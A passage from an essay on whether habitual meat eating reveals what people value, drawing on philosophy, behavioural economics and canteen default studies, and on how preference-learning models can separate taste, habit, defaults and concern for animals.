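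Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, go further and treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They look to differences in prices or incomes to explain why people behave differently, and they count time and skill as part of the price. In their model, a household combines food, time and skill to produce what it really wants, such as a good dinner. Someone who has cooked chicken for years can make a good chicken dinner with little effort but would need practice to do the same with lentils, so she may keep cooking chicken even if she would enjoy a well-made dal just as much.

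They explain habit in a similar way. Deciding takes time and information, so it can be cheaper to repeat an old choice than to make a new one. Their example is a shopper who looks for a cheap seller, then keeps going back until the information is out of date. The best number of purchases between searches is roughly

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

where $C$ is the cost of a search, $p$ is the price of the item, and $\delta$ is the rate at which the old choice gets worse with each purchase. Suppose that lunch costs €5, that comparing the dishes properly would cost the woman in the canteen €1 in time and effort, and that her usual choice becomes 0.1% worse value with each lunch. Then $r$ is 20, so she should compare the dishes about once every four working weeks and otherwise take the chicken without thinking. Her habit would be a sensible way to get what she wants.

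Stigler and Becker say that their view that tastes hardly differ between people can't be directly proved and should be judged by how useful it is. If they're right, a vegetarian and a heavy meat eater differ in what they pay, earn and know, and we can learn little from their diets about any difference in what they care about.

The main difficulty for this position is that people's choices conflict. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed how employees joined the pension plan. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The lunch forms at the Copenhagen conferences produced an even larger gap. If every choice reveals a preference, many of these people preferred whichever option was the default.

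A defender could reply that the options were different, because getting meat automatically is not the same as getting it by asking. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if the description of an option includes everything about how it was offered, no option ever appears in more than one choice. We could then infer nothing from the woman's choice on Monday about what she would prefer on Tuesday.

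### Wanting something without valuing it

Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that wanting something is different from valuing it (thinking it good or worthwhile). His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees nothing good in doing so. More commonly, people value what they want, but want it more strongly than they value it. The woman might think a tasty lunch is worth something and sparing a chicken is worth more, yet want the lunch more.

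Watson defines a person's values as the aims and principles she would put forward, when calm and honest with herself, as part of a good and defensible life. Wants that come from upbringing don't automatically count as values. A man may feel that divorce is wicked because his parents taught him so, yet see no reason to stay married. Similarly, someone who grew up with meat at every dinner could feel that a meal without it is incomplete, but not believe that it is.

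One objection is that anyone can profess admirable values in a cool moment, and if a person's lunches can never count against what she says, we can't test her claim to care about chickens. Watson partly accepts this. He thinks valuing something involves being disposed to pursue it, so if a supposed value never moved someone to act in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence she didn't hold it. The woman's concern for chickens therefore has to affect some of her choices, perhaps which eggs she buys, but not necessarily every lunch.

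The account may also require too much of people with a limited capacity for evaluation, such as children, a worry that Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson* raises as a question for students. Most adults haven't worked out a systematic view of the good life either. Watson admits this, but says we all have some long-term aims and principles we are willing to defend.

### Setting some choices aside

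Beshears and colleagues draw a similar economic distinction between revealed preferences, which fit what people do, and normative preferences, which represent people's true interests. They accept many simple choices at face value, such as a child's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But they think the two kinds of preference are more likely to differ when people choose passively, when the decision is complex, when people have little experience of the options, when someone is marketing to them, and when benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Several of these conditions could apply in the canteen. For example, the woman may be accepting a default and may never have tried the curry.

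Timing causes trouble because people are drawn to immediate rewards, as the simulated diner was when it went into the Donut Store. Suppose that by giving up chicken on Friday, the woman would lose 4 units of pleasure at lunch and gain 6 units of satisfaction later, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. On Monday both effects are in the future, so the curry is ahead by ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. On Friday the loss of pleasure is immediate, so the curry is behind by 4 − ½ × 6 = 1. She sincerely plans to have the curry and then takes the chicken. Beshears and colleagues use the same numbers for an investment that a person keeps putting off.

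Bernheim and Rangel are cautious about concluding that Monday's plan shows her values and Friday's lunch shows her weakness. Some people would trust the plan because she made it away from temptation, while others would say that she can only appreciate how good the chicken is when it is in front of her. Asking her which choice to trust doesn't settle the matter, because she would have to answer either at the counter or away from it, which raises the same question.

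Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule that leaves such conflicts unresolved. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the choice that may affect what a person does but that someone choosing for her should ignore. A prominent default is an ancillary condition, but hunger is not, because it affects how much she would enjoy the food. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if she never picks the second when the first is available.

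At the Copenhagen conferences, people chose between two buffets, and the ancillary condition was which buffet the form set as the default. For the roughly 81% of people who would have accepted either default, the rule can't determine which buffet they preferred.

Researchers who set choices aside risk keeping only the ones they approve of. Bernheim and Rangel try to prevent this by requiring evidence that the person misunderstood the options, not just that the choice looks unwise. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. We can discount that choice because the visitors didn't see the traffic, without deciding how much people ought to value their lives. They also don't think the more frequent choice should always take priority, since the person may have made a rare choice under unusually good conditions. A year of hurried chicken lunches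 doesn't necessarily outweigh one decision the woman thought through.

This method has limited use for learning about values. Bernheim and Rangel want to guide someone choosing for another person, and they avoid claims about what that person "truly" prefers. If the woman took the chicken under every condition, they would advise a colleague to order it for her, but they wouldn't conclude that she thinks chickens don't matter.

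### What an unthinking act can express

Watson, like Beshears and colleagues, gives people a way to disown some of what they do. The philosopher Bill Pollard's work on habit suggests that this can go too far. In *Habits in Action* (2002), he describes habitual action as repeated and automatic, but also as under the person's control, which makes her responsible for it. He adds that people acting out of habit often have no reason in mind, but can still be acting rationally.

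The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues more broadly that people can act on what they care about without realising it. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he would deny that this is a good reason to help. Similarly, a man who says that animals are there to be eaten may be unable to bring himself to eat a rabbit. His reluctance could be better evidence of how much he cares about animals than his stated opinion is.

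Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, defines a preference as an overall comparative evaluation that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including moral considerations. This is more demanding than Samuelson's definition, since a person can choose something without having evaluated it. But she doesn't have to evaluate it afresh each time. If the woman once compared the chicken with the curry and has taken the chicken ever since, her habit could still reflect that evaluation.

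Some habits don't reflect what a person wants. *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) gives the examples of putting the kettle on in the morning, driving past a turning and biting one's nails. The driver controls the car, but missing the turning doesn't show that she wanted to go somewhere else.

A defender of the third position can reply that control matters because it lets people correct themselves. The driver turns back when she notices her mistake, while someone who finds that he has put the kettle on out of habit is usually happy to have the tea. Kalis and Ometto ask when goals guide a habit closely enough for us to say that the person acts for a reason. Willingness to correct the habit is one plausible sign, but an imperfect one, because a person may notice a habit such as nail-biting, dislike it and still find it hard to stop.

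### Taste

Taste plausibly expresses a value. Watson says that people can value eating because they enjoy it, even though the enjoyment depends on an appetite they didn't choose. He suggests imagining a life in which tasteless capsules provided all our nourishment and we never felt hungry. Most people would think they had lost something worthwhile. If the woman takes the chicken because she enjoys it, her choice shows that she values a pleasant meal. That value concerns her own pleasure, though, and many people who care a great deal about animals share it.

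There are two reasons for doubt. First, people can crave food they don't think is worth eating, and a craving may lead someone to order the same meal as a considered liking would. Second, people who object to where a food came from may not count the pleasure of eating it in its favour at all. Watson contrasts a man who chooses celibacy but regards giving up sex as a real loss with one who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in resisting them. Similarly, one vegetarian might miss bacon and think giving it up is a worthwhile sacrifice, while another might occasionally crave it but see nothing good in eating it.

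Pleasure can express a value even when it depends on what people believe about the food. Beshears and colleagues discuss people who prefer Pepsi in blind tastings but enjoy drinking Coke from a Coke bottle, and suggest that buying Coke might not be a mistake for them. Meat is a harder case. If the woman enjoys her chicken only because she doesn't know how the bird lived, she values the pleasure, but we can't tell whether she would still value it if she knew.

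### Price

Price is a constraint, not something a person values, but we can learn from people's responses to price changes how much of one thing they will give up for another. If a shopper pays €1 extra for higher-welfare chicken, the difference in welfare is worth at least €1 to her, assuming she didn't buy it for the flavour.

We learn less when she refuses to pay the extra €1, because a better-paid colleague might pay it without caring about chickens any more than she does.

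Price can constrain what people choose, but it can also matter to them because of their values. Some people think thrift is good in itself, and others save money on lunch so that they can spend it on their children. When these people choose the cheaper dish, they are expressing those values.

### Effort and defaults

Saving time and effort is a real reason to choose one food over another. If lentils take an hour to cook and chicken takes twenty minutes, someone who chooses the chicken may have better things to do with the other forty minutes, and it would be odd to say that convenience distorted their choice.

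A default is different because it changes what people have to do to choose, not what they get. A useful test from Bernheim and Rangel is whether a feature would still matter if someone else made the decision. The hour it takes to cook the lentils would still matter, because the woman would have to spend it even if a colleague decided what she cooked tonight. But if the colleague filled in her conference form, it would no longer matter which buffet the form listed first.

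The division is less neat in practice. People who keep a default to avoid a fuss, or because they take it as a recommendation, have a reason, even if it has nothing to do with food. Beshears and colleagues also mention procrastination, where people judge that a default isn't best for them but accept it because they plan to change it soon.

### Habit

Of the four drivers, habit in the strict sense has the weakest claim to express a value. If seeing the counter makes the woman choose chicken, and would do so even if she no longer wanted it, her lunch doesn't depend on any current judgement about food, money or animals. A default she doesn't notice is similar, but she would probably notice it once her lunch arrived, whereas a habit can continue even after she notices it.

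All three positions give some grounds for resisting this. Stigler and Becker would say that her habit saves her the effort of deciding. Watson could allow that she values having a routine. On Pollard's account she is responsible for the habit, so letting it continue may reflect something about her. But these replies work best for a habit that still gets her a lunch she wants. If she has gone off chicken and keeps taking it, the routine saves her little, and she will presumably want to change it once she notices. Few meat eaters seem to be in this position, since researchers have found such habits hard to produce in people. The driver with the weakest link to values may therefore explain only a small part of what people eat.

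### If she cared, wouldn't she make the effort?

When students had to walk 3.5 metres to read a menu with meat on it, most didn't choose meat. People can easily turn findings like this into an argument that someone who won't walk a few steps or tick a box to avoid eating a chicken can't care much about chickens.

The argument is sound under certain conditions. Let $v$ be the most that the woman would give up to spare a chicken, in euros, if she thought about it clearly. She will take the curry if

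$$\theta q v > c + d$$

where $c$ is the inconvenience of getting the curry and $d$ is how much more she likes the chicken. As in the model of carbon labels, $\theta$ is how much attention she pays, and $q$ is how much good she thinks her choice will do, where 1 means sparing one bird. If she takes the chicken, we can infer that $v$ is at most $(c+d)/(\theta q)$.

Suppose that avoiding the inconvenience is worth 20 cents to her and that she likes the chicken 50 cents more than the curry. If she is fully aware of the issue and believes that taking the curry would spare a bird, choosing the chicken is strong evidence that her concern is small, worth no more than 70 cents. If her attention is only 0.1 and she thinks her choice has an even chance of making a difference, the same choice is very weak evidence, because her concern could be worth as much as €14.

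The argument therefore works only if she noticed that she had a choice, knew what was at stake and had an alternative she could reasonably take. If she were allergic to lentils and would otherwise go hungry, choosing chicken wouldn't show that she cares little about chickens. Her repeated choices can help rule out inattention, but only if something drew her attention to the issue at least some of the time. If she has often stood at the counter thinking about chickens and has never given up anything for them, even Watson would start to doubt that she values their welfare.

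People who make the argument tend to apply it only to animals. In Copenhagen, few people who received the meat default made the small effort of asking for vegetarian food, and few who received the vegetarian default asked for meat. If the first result suggests that people cared little about animals, the second suggests that they cared little about meat. The results therefore can't show that most of these people cared more about eating meat than about animals.

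We can also be too quick to excuse meat eating as a failure to act on one's values. *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* accepts that weakness of will explains some meat eating, but argues that many consumers are not fully convinced that they ought to eat less. A person like this may not have made the judgement that others attribute to her, in which case taking the chicken isn't a failure to act on it.

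### Testing whether a choice expresses a value

Outcome devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill of a food, can help show whether they choose it out of habit or because they want it, but someone who wants a food may not value it. A person who wishes she didn't crave bacon will order less of it once she has had her fill, just as someone who values it would.

A second test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the dishes. If the woman takes the chicken wherever it is on the counter, she probably has some preference for it. If she takes whatever is in front, we learn only that any preference she has between the two dishes is too weak to overcome the difference in position. The test works only if the change is irrelevant to her. Moving the curry to another building would also change what she chooses, but the walk gives her a good reason to choose differently.

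Neither test shows whether she stands by her choice. To find out, researchers can ask her later, when the chicken no longer tempts her. Watson notes that a desire can temporarily influence what a person judges to be good, so she may later regret giving in to it. Regret is therefore some evidence that the choice went against her values, and a lack of regret is weaker evidence that it didn't.

### Meat that people regret eating

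For *Paths that lead astray*, Laffan, Lades and Delaney recruited 633 people in the UK who intended to eat less meat and asked them, on up to two days, about each meal of the previous day. Eating meat doesn't always mean breaking a resolution, since someone who plans to cut down may never have meant to skip the Sunday roast, so the researchers used regret to identify the meals most likely to conflict with people's intentions.

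People wanted meat at about a third of 2,777 meals and ate it at 26.9%. They regretted eating it at 12.5% of all meals, or about 46% of the meals with meat. Regret here means any rating from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale, so some of it may have been slight.

People who wanted to eat less meat for the sake of animals ate it about as often as the other participants, but their odds of eating it and regretting it were about 59% higher. They ate meat and regretted it on roughly 15% of occasions, compared with roughly 10% for the others. Someone who looked only at what they ate would have missed this difference.

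The table converts some of the other results into approximate percentages. The rows for taste, craving and cost are for meals where people rated that factor's importance one point above average on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Meals | Meat eaten | Meat eaten and regretted | Share of meat meals regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Taste more important | 34% | 12.5% | 37% |
| Craving more important | 31% | 15% | 49% |
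| Cost more important | 29% | 16% | 55% |
| Someone else chose the food | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Routine | 24% | 10% | 43% |
| Not routine | 35% | 18% | 53% |

When taste mattered more, people ate meat more often but were no more likely to eat it and regret it. This fits the view that people value taste and will stand by that value even when they are trying to cut down. They seem to have been less comfortable with eating meat when cost mattered more, as we would expect if they had eaten it because of its price. The differences for craving, routine meals and other people's choices could be due to chance.

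There is also no sign that people regret routine meals more than other meals, which again counts against habit as the main reason that people don't eat as they intend. But a meal counted as "routine" if the person described it as fairly regular, and people don't necessarily choose regular meals automatically. They may also think less about routine meals, and so be less likely to regret them.

Regret has its own problems as a test. Some people may have felt it only because they were asked about it, or reported it because it seemed the right answer. Others may have been thinking of their health, which was a more common reason for cutting down than animal welfare. Everyone in the study already intended to eat less meat, so we can't tell from the results how often other meat eaters regret their meals. Someone who has persuaded herself that farm animals live well may feel no regret, but might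 if she learned otherwise. It would be better to ask people why they regretted a meal and whether they would make the same choice again.

### A preference about lunch and a judgement about animals

Even a choice that passes all of these tests expresses only a preference about lunch. If the woman takes the chicken wherever it is on the counter, takes it only when she wants it, and never regrets it, we can conclude that she prefers it, all things considered. This preference, in Hausman's sense, may already include some concern for the bird that flavour and price outweighed.

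Unlike her choice of lunch, her judgement about how farmers should treat chickens covers birds she will never eat, and she can hold it when she isn't hungry or choosing anything. She might refuse to pay 50 cents more for a higher-welfare chicken lunch but vote for a law that gave every chicken more room and raised the price of her lunch by the same 50 cents. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because the law would improve the lives of millions of birds, while her own purchase would affect one at most.

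Avoiding chicken doesn't necessarily express concern for chickens either. A colleague who dislikes the taste might have the curry every day and think that farmers may treat their birds however they like. Someone who looked only at their lunches might conclude that he cares more about chickens than she does.

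## Separating the drivers in a model that learns preferences

The woman in the canteen cares about chickens but eats chicken, while her colleague doesn't care about them and eats curry. A preference learner given only their lunch choices has to rely on assumptions about why they made them, and those assumptions can halve or double the strength of the preference it infers.

### Three ways to treat a driver

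People who design a preference-learning model can count a driver, such as habit or price, as part of what a person wants, treat it as noise, or give it its own term in the model.

The first approach gives each dish a single utility that includes everything that makes the woman more likely to pick it. This is reasonable for flavour, since someone who picks chicken because she enjoys it does want it. It is less reasonable for a default, because the learner will infer that she wants chicken more in canteens that serve it automatically.

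The second approach uses a lower consistency parameter, $\alpha$, to model her as following her preferences less reliably. This suits accidents such as misreading the menu, but not biases such as favoring the default option.

The third approach adds a separate term to the log-odds of choosing meat:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{meat})}{P(\text{vegetarian})} = \alpha w + d$$

Here $w$ is how much more she wants the meat dish than the vegetarian one, and $d$ is the push from the default, which is positive when meat is the default and negative when the vegetarian dish is. Designers can add terms for price, position on the counter or yesterday's lunch, but they can estimate a term only if its driver varies in the data.

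Giving a driver its own term in the model doesn't settle whether it expresses a value. Designers could estimate how strongly price affects the woman's choices and still conclude that she values thrift.

### Mistaking bias for noise

The second approach went wrong when Evans and colleagues applied it to a simulated diner whose route passed the Donut Store. The learner that made no allowance for temptation inferred that the diner preferred donuts, and it could account for the one trip in three that ended at the Vegetarian Cafe only as a random slip. This made its predictions about future trips vague.

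A learner that allowed for temptation could explain the trip to the cafe, when the diner took a longer route that avoided the Donut Store, perhaps because they expected to give in if they walked past it. The woman in the canteen might likewise take a longer route to the till to avoid passing the chicken. A learner that only counts lunches would miss this detour, and one that treats every departure from the shortest path as noise would learn nothing from it.

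Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe. This is a bare majority, but it suggests that people don't simply assume that someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

Allowing for temptation helps only if temptation caused the diner's choice. In another experiment, 31 people saw a diner walk towards the cafe but end up with donuts, and were told nothing about what the diner liked or knew. Two explanations were each more common than temptation. One was that the diner had a false belief, such as not knowing that a closer donut shop was open, and the other was that the diner liked the particular shop they went to.

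In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had a learner infer what they wanted. A learner that wrongly treated these biases as random noise sometimes did worse than one that ignored the people's choices and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias helped even when its exact strength was wrong.

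More surprisingly, when the learner had the right model, most of the biases could make people's wants easier to infer than perfect rationality would. One example is a driver stuck behind other cars. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, so the learner can't infer that preference from her driving. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays put if she doesn't.

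In these simulations, the researchers knew both the bias and the true preference. With real people, they know neither. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explains that any behaviour fits any set of wants if we can assume anything about how people turn wants into choices.

Designers therefore have to make some assumptions. Shah and colleagues tested learners that inferred a simulated person's biases from tasks where the person's wants were already known, then used those biases to infer the person's wants in other tasks. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used to model the person's planning was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. In a canteen, researchers could do the equivalent by watching what the woman orders on days when they already know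 which dish she wants, perhaps because she has just eaten her fill of the other one.

### The same diner under two defaults

Suppose the woman eats in two canteens with the same dishes at the same prices. In the first, staff serve chicken unless she asks for the curry, and she has chicken 80% of the time. In the second, they serve curry unless she asks for chicken, and she has chicken 50% of the time. Her log-odds of choosing meat are 1.39 in the first canteen and 0 in the second.

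Assume that the two defaults are equally strong and push in opposite directions, and set $\alpha$ at 1. Then

$$w + d = 1.39 \qquad\qquad w - d = 0$$

Adding the equations gives $2w = 1.39$, so her preference for meat is 0.69. The default effect is also 0.69. If staff asked her which dish she wanted without setting a default, she would choose chicken about 67% of the time.

A learner with data from only the first canteen would make a different inference under each of the three treatments:

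| Treatment of the default | Inferred preference for meat | Predicted meat share with a vegetarian default |
|---|---|---|
| Part of what she wants | 1.39 | 80% |
| Noise, with $\alpha$ halved to 0.5 | 2.77 | 80% |
| Own term, with the default effect known to be 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |

The second row is the least intuitive. Assuming that the woman is noisier raises the learner's estimate of how much she wants chicken, even if the reason for assuming it was a suspicion that her lunches don't reflect what she really wants. A noisier diner would tend towards an even split, so she would need a stronger preference to still have chicken 80% of the time. Since $\alpha w$ has to equal 1.39, halving $\alpha$ doubles $w$ to 2.77.

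Each lunch is also less informative about a noisier diner. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the learner needs four times as many lunches as with $\alpha$ at 1 to estimate the size of her preference within the same margin. After 100 lunches, the standard error is about 0.25 if $\alpha$ is 1 and about 0.50 if it is 0.5. The estimate doubles too, so the learner is less sure how strong her preference is but exactly as confident that she prefers meat.

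Data from the second canteen solve this problem only if the learner has a term for the default. Without one, it could treat her choices in the second canteen as random and keep its estimate from the first. That explanation would fail if she had chicken less than half the time there, because noise alone can't push her choices past an even split.

The answer of 0.69 also assumes that the two defaults are equally strong. If only the meat default had an effect, she would have no preference between the dishes. If only the vegetarian default had an effect, her preference for meat would be the full 1.39. The two canteens therefore show only that she would choose chicken between 50% and 80% of the time with no default. A third canteen, where staff ask everyone what they want, would give a more precise answer.

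### Many diners, each seen once

Researchers often have one choice from each of many people instead of many choices from one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what researchers can infer from such data. Suppose that 80% of diners take meat when it is the default, that 50% take it when the vegetarian dish is the default, and that each diner's default is random. Suppose also that making a dish the default never makes anyone less likely to take it.

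In this example, 20% of diners would ask for the vegetarian dish even if meat were the default, and 50% would ask for meat even if it weren't. These people choose the same dish either way, so Goldin and Reck treat their choices as showing what they prefer. Among them, 50 out of 70, or about 71%, prefer meat. The remaining 30% of diners take whatever the default is, which doesn't reveal what they prefer. The share of all diners who prefer meat is therefore between 50% and 80%, depending on how many of this 30% prefer it.

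In the Copenhagen conference experiment, about 13% of people asked for meat and about 6% asked for vegetarian food. By the same method, 68% of those who would ask for their preferred dish whichever dish was the default prefer meat. But the share of all participants who prefer meat could be anywhere from 13% to 94%, because so many people took the default.

It is risky to assume that people who follow defaults share everyone else's preferences. Goldin and Reck applied their method to workplace pensions and found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol. In a canteen, people with strong preferences are more likely to ask for something other than the default dish, and meat eaters' preferences about lunch may be stronger or weaker than vegetarians'.

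To learn more about the people who follow defaults, researchers could change how easily the default sways them without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck give the example of asking some people to remember a ten-digit number while they choose. A canteen could do the opposite and give diners more time. Suppose this lowers meat's share from 80% to 75% under the meat default, and raises it from 50% to 60% under the vegetarian default. Then another 5% of diners ask for the vegetarian dish and another 10% ask for meat, so two thirds of the people who stopped following the default prefer meat.

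None of this corrects a bias that affects diners under both defaults. If a man who is trying to eat less meat gives in to temptation whichever dish is the default, the method will count him as someone who prefers meat.

### Separating taste from concern for animals

Even if the learner has correctly estimated that the woman's preference for meat is 0.69, this is the balance of everything she likes and dislikes about the chicken compared with the curry. If $t$ is how much better she likes the taste and $c$ is how much her concern for chickens counts against it, then

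$$w = t - c = 0.69$$

As in the choice between chicken and a matched substitute, a mild liking for the taste with no concern for the animal would give the same result as a strong liking with a lot of concern. Seeing more lunches won't help the learner tell these apart, because every chicken dish both tastes of chicken and comes from a chicken.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) encountered a milder form of this problem in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first estimates how well each option serves each of several values, then estimates the weight a person gives each value. They tested it on simulated travellers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's, and found that correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. In a choice between one meat dish and one vegetarian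 dish, taste and concern are perfectly correlated, so the weights are impossible to learn. Their method also assumes that values are the main guide to what people do, which is in question with meat eating.

To separate taste from concern, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. Suppose staff ask everyone what they want, so there is no default, and replace the usual chicken with higher-welfare chicken that costs and tastes the same. The woman now has the meat dish 75% of the time instead of 67%. Her log-odds of choosing it rise from 0.69 to 1.10, so the difference in welfare is worth about 0.41 to her.

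Dividing this by her response to price would express it in euros. If each extra euro lowered the log-odds by 0.47, as in the Dutch choice experiment, the welfare difference would be worth about €0.87 to her. This figure doesn't depend on $\alpha$, because more noise would shrink her responses to welfare and price by the same proportion.

But 0.41 isn't a measure of all her concern for chickens. It covers only the difference between the two farms, and the better one may still keep its birds in conditions that she dislikes. It also leaves out her views on killing, because both farms send their chickens to slaughter. The following two diners would behave identically:

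| | First diner | Second diner |
|---|---|---|
| How much better the chicken tastes | 1.10 | 4.10 |
| Concern about how the usual farm treats birds | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Concern about killing them | 0 | 3.00 |
| Preference for the usual chicken | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Preference for the higher-welfare chicken, if it removes the concern about treatment | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The second diner thinks that killing chickens is seriously wrong and also loves eating them. To detect this, researchers would need to offer a dish that differs from the chicken only in whether anyone killed a bird for it. Meat grown from cells might work if diners believed it tasted the same. Someone who objects only to the killing might not respond to the higher-welfare chicken, so a learner that relied on the welfare test could infer that she doesn't care about chickens.

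The test can also overstate concern. Anderson and Barrett found that people enjoyed the same meat less when they thought it came from a factory farm. If the woman thinks higher-welfare chicken tastes better or is healthier, some of the 0.41 reflects benefits she expects for herself. Researchers could check this by asking her to rate both kinds of chicken, with and without the label.

### Telling habit from stable taste

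A person who had chicken yesterday is more likely than average to have it today. This might be because eating it yesterday strengthened a habit, or because people who like chicken tend to choose it on both days.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first case true state dependence, meaning that a past event changes the chance of a future one. The second is spurious state dependence, meaning that the past event only reveals something that was already true of the person. He illustrates both with people drawing red and black balls from urns. If each person's urn has a different mix that never changes, past draws help to predict future ones without affecting them. If every red ball someone draws adds more red balls to their urn, past draws change the chances of future ones.

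Spurious dependence can be large. Suppose that half the staff choose chicken over curry 80% of the time, the other half do so 20% of the time, and yesterday's meal doesn't affect today's choice. Among all staff, 68% of those who had chicken yesterday have it again today, compared with 32% of those who had curry. A learner that assumed everyone had the same taste would infer a strong habit that doesn't exist.

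We can separate habit from stable preference by following each person over time and comparing her choices after different lunches. Suppose the woman has chicken on 85% of the days after she had chicken and 60% of the days after she had curry. In the long run she will have it 80% of the time, the same as a diner with no habit and a stable preference of 1.39 in log-odds. But her chicken lunches come in longer runs, averaging nearly seven days instead of five. Her log-odds of having chicken are 1.73 after a chicken day and 0.41 after a curry day, a difference of about 1.33 due to yesterday's lunch. If we assume that curry days create no habit, her underlying preference for meat is only 0.41. If they create an equally strong habit of eating curry, it is 1.07.

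Comparing her with herself still isn't enough if something else changes gradually. She might decide in January to eat less meat and lose interest by March. Her lunches with and without meat would then come in runs, even if no lunch affected the next. Her recent lunches would also predict the next one better than older ones did. Heckman found this pattern in whether married women had jobs. For women past their childbearing years, having worked before did seem to make them more likely to work, but analyses that didn't properly allow for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

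Heckman also showed that an analysis that overestimates the effect of past work will underestimate how much having children reduces women's employment. By the same reasoning, a model that overestimates the effect of habit may underestimate how much a lasting concern for animals reduces meat eating.

Researchers studying shopping have tried to deal with these problems. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) allowed flexibly for differences in shoppers' tastes and for temporary changes in those tastes, and still found that shoppers tended to buy the same brands again. They considered several explanations, including loyalty formed by buying a brand before and the effort of searching for another one.

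Studies like this usually rely on discounts. A sale persuades some people to try a different brand, and researchers see whether they stick with it after the price goes back up. The results also depend on how researchers treat the start of the record, since a shopper's first recorded purchase reflects years of earlier ones. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) found that common shortcuts for handling these missing earlier purchases can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the record is fairly long.

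Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, used hurricanes instead of discounts. People rush to buy bottled water before a hurricane, so shops probably run out of some brands and customers have to buy others. The study followed 15,838 American households through fourteen hurricanes. If buying a brand makes people more likely to buy it again, some of these households should have stuck with the new brand, but they went straight back to their earlier pattern. Levine and Seiler did find an effect of past purchases when they applied the standard method to bottled water. They suggest that discounts may coincide with advertising or better shelf positions that continue to affect sales after the discount ends.

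This study looked at bottled water, and only at the effect of the most recent purchase, so it doesn't show that meat eaters have no habits. But it does suggest a good test for canteens. If the chicken delivery fails one morning and everyone has to eat curry, researchers can check whether regulars eat less chicken than usual the next day. The meat-free month in Bonn lasted longer, so it also gave diners time to discover vegetarian dishes they liked.

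Finding true state dependence wouldn't show that the woman has a habit in the strict sense. Yesterday's chicken could make her choose chicken today because the counter has become a stronger cue, because eating it has made her want it more, or because she learned that the canteen cooks it well. An outcome devaluation test could help identify the first.

### Models of choices over time

Economists and computer scientists have developed similar ways to infer people's preferences from a series of choices. In economics, dynamic discrete choice models assume that people consider how each choice affects their later options. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward someone is pursuing from their actions, where "reward" means much the same as utility. Evans and colleagues' model is an example of inverse reinforcement learning.

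Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that common versions of the two methods use the same formula for the chance of each choice but interpret its randomness differently. Economists assume that the woman always takes the dish she wants most that day. Her choices look random only because the observer doesn't know everything that matters to her, such as that she had chicken the night before. In a common version of inverse reinforcement learning, the formula comes from adding a reward for randomness, as if she liked to mix up her choices for its own sake. Rawat and Rust question why people would value randomness.

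The formula fits her lunches equally well on either interpretation, but the economic one gives a reason not to dismiss what a learner treats as noise. Suppose she has curry on the days when she has read about chicken farms. If the learner has no data on her reading, its record will show only an occasional curry, and her concern for chickens will be part of the noise. If it had that data, it could give this influence its own term.

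With both approaches, different wants can explain the same behaviour. How much this problem matters depends on what the model is for. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. A route can be a good recommendation even if the model is wrong about why people take it.

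Economists more often want to predict what people would do in a situation that hasn't arisen before. Denmark has long had very high taxes on new cars, so there was little past data on how people respond to lower ones. Researchers estimated what Danish car buyers want and used those estimates to simulate the effect of lower taxes. A model that only copies the woman's past lunches can predict what she will eat tomorrow if the canteen's default is still meat. To predict what she would eat with no default, or if higher-welfare chicken were offered, a model similarly has to separate the influences on her choice.

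### People who are still learning what they like

Most of these models assume that people already know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about someone who is still finding out, such as a film fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

They first consider a person whose choices improve until the average enjoyment she loses by not always choosing the best option falls towards zero. They prove that an observer can in general learn only which option she likes best. If the woman tries both dishes and then has chicken every day, the observer can't tell whether she likes it far more than the curry or only just as much.

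If someone keeps choosing dishes she likes less sometimes, and does so less often the less she likes them, an observer can eventually work out from how often she chooses each dish how much more she likes one than the other. The woman's occasional curries are therefore valuable evidence. If she had chicken every day, the observer could not use her lunches to set an upper limit on how much she prefers it.

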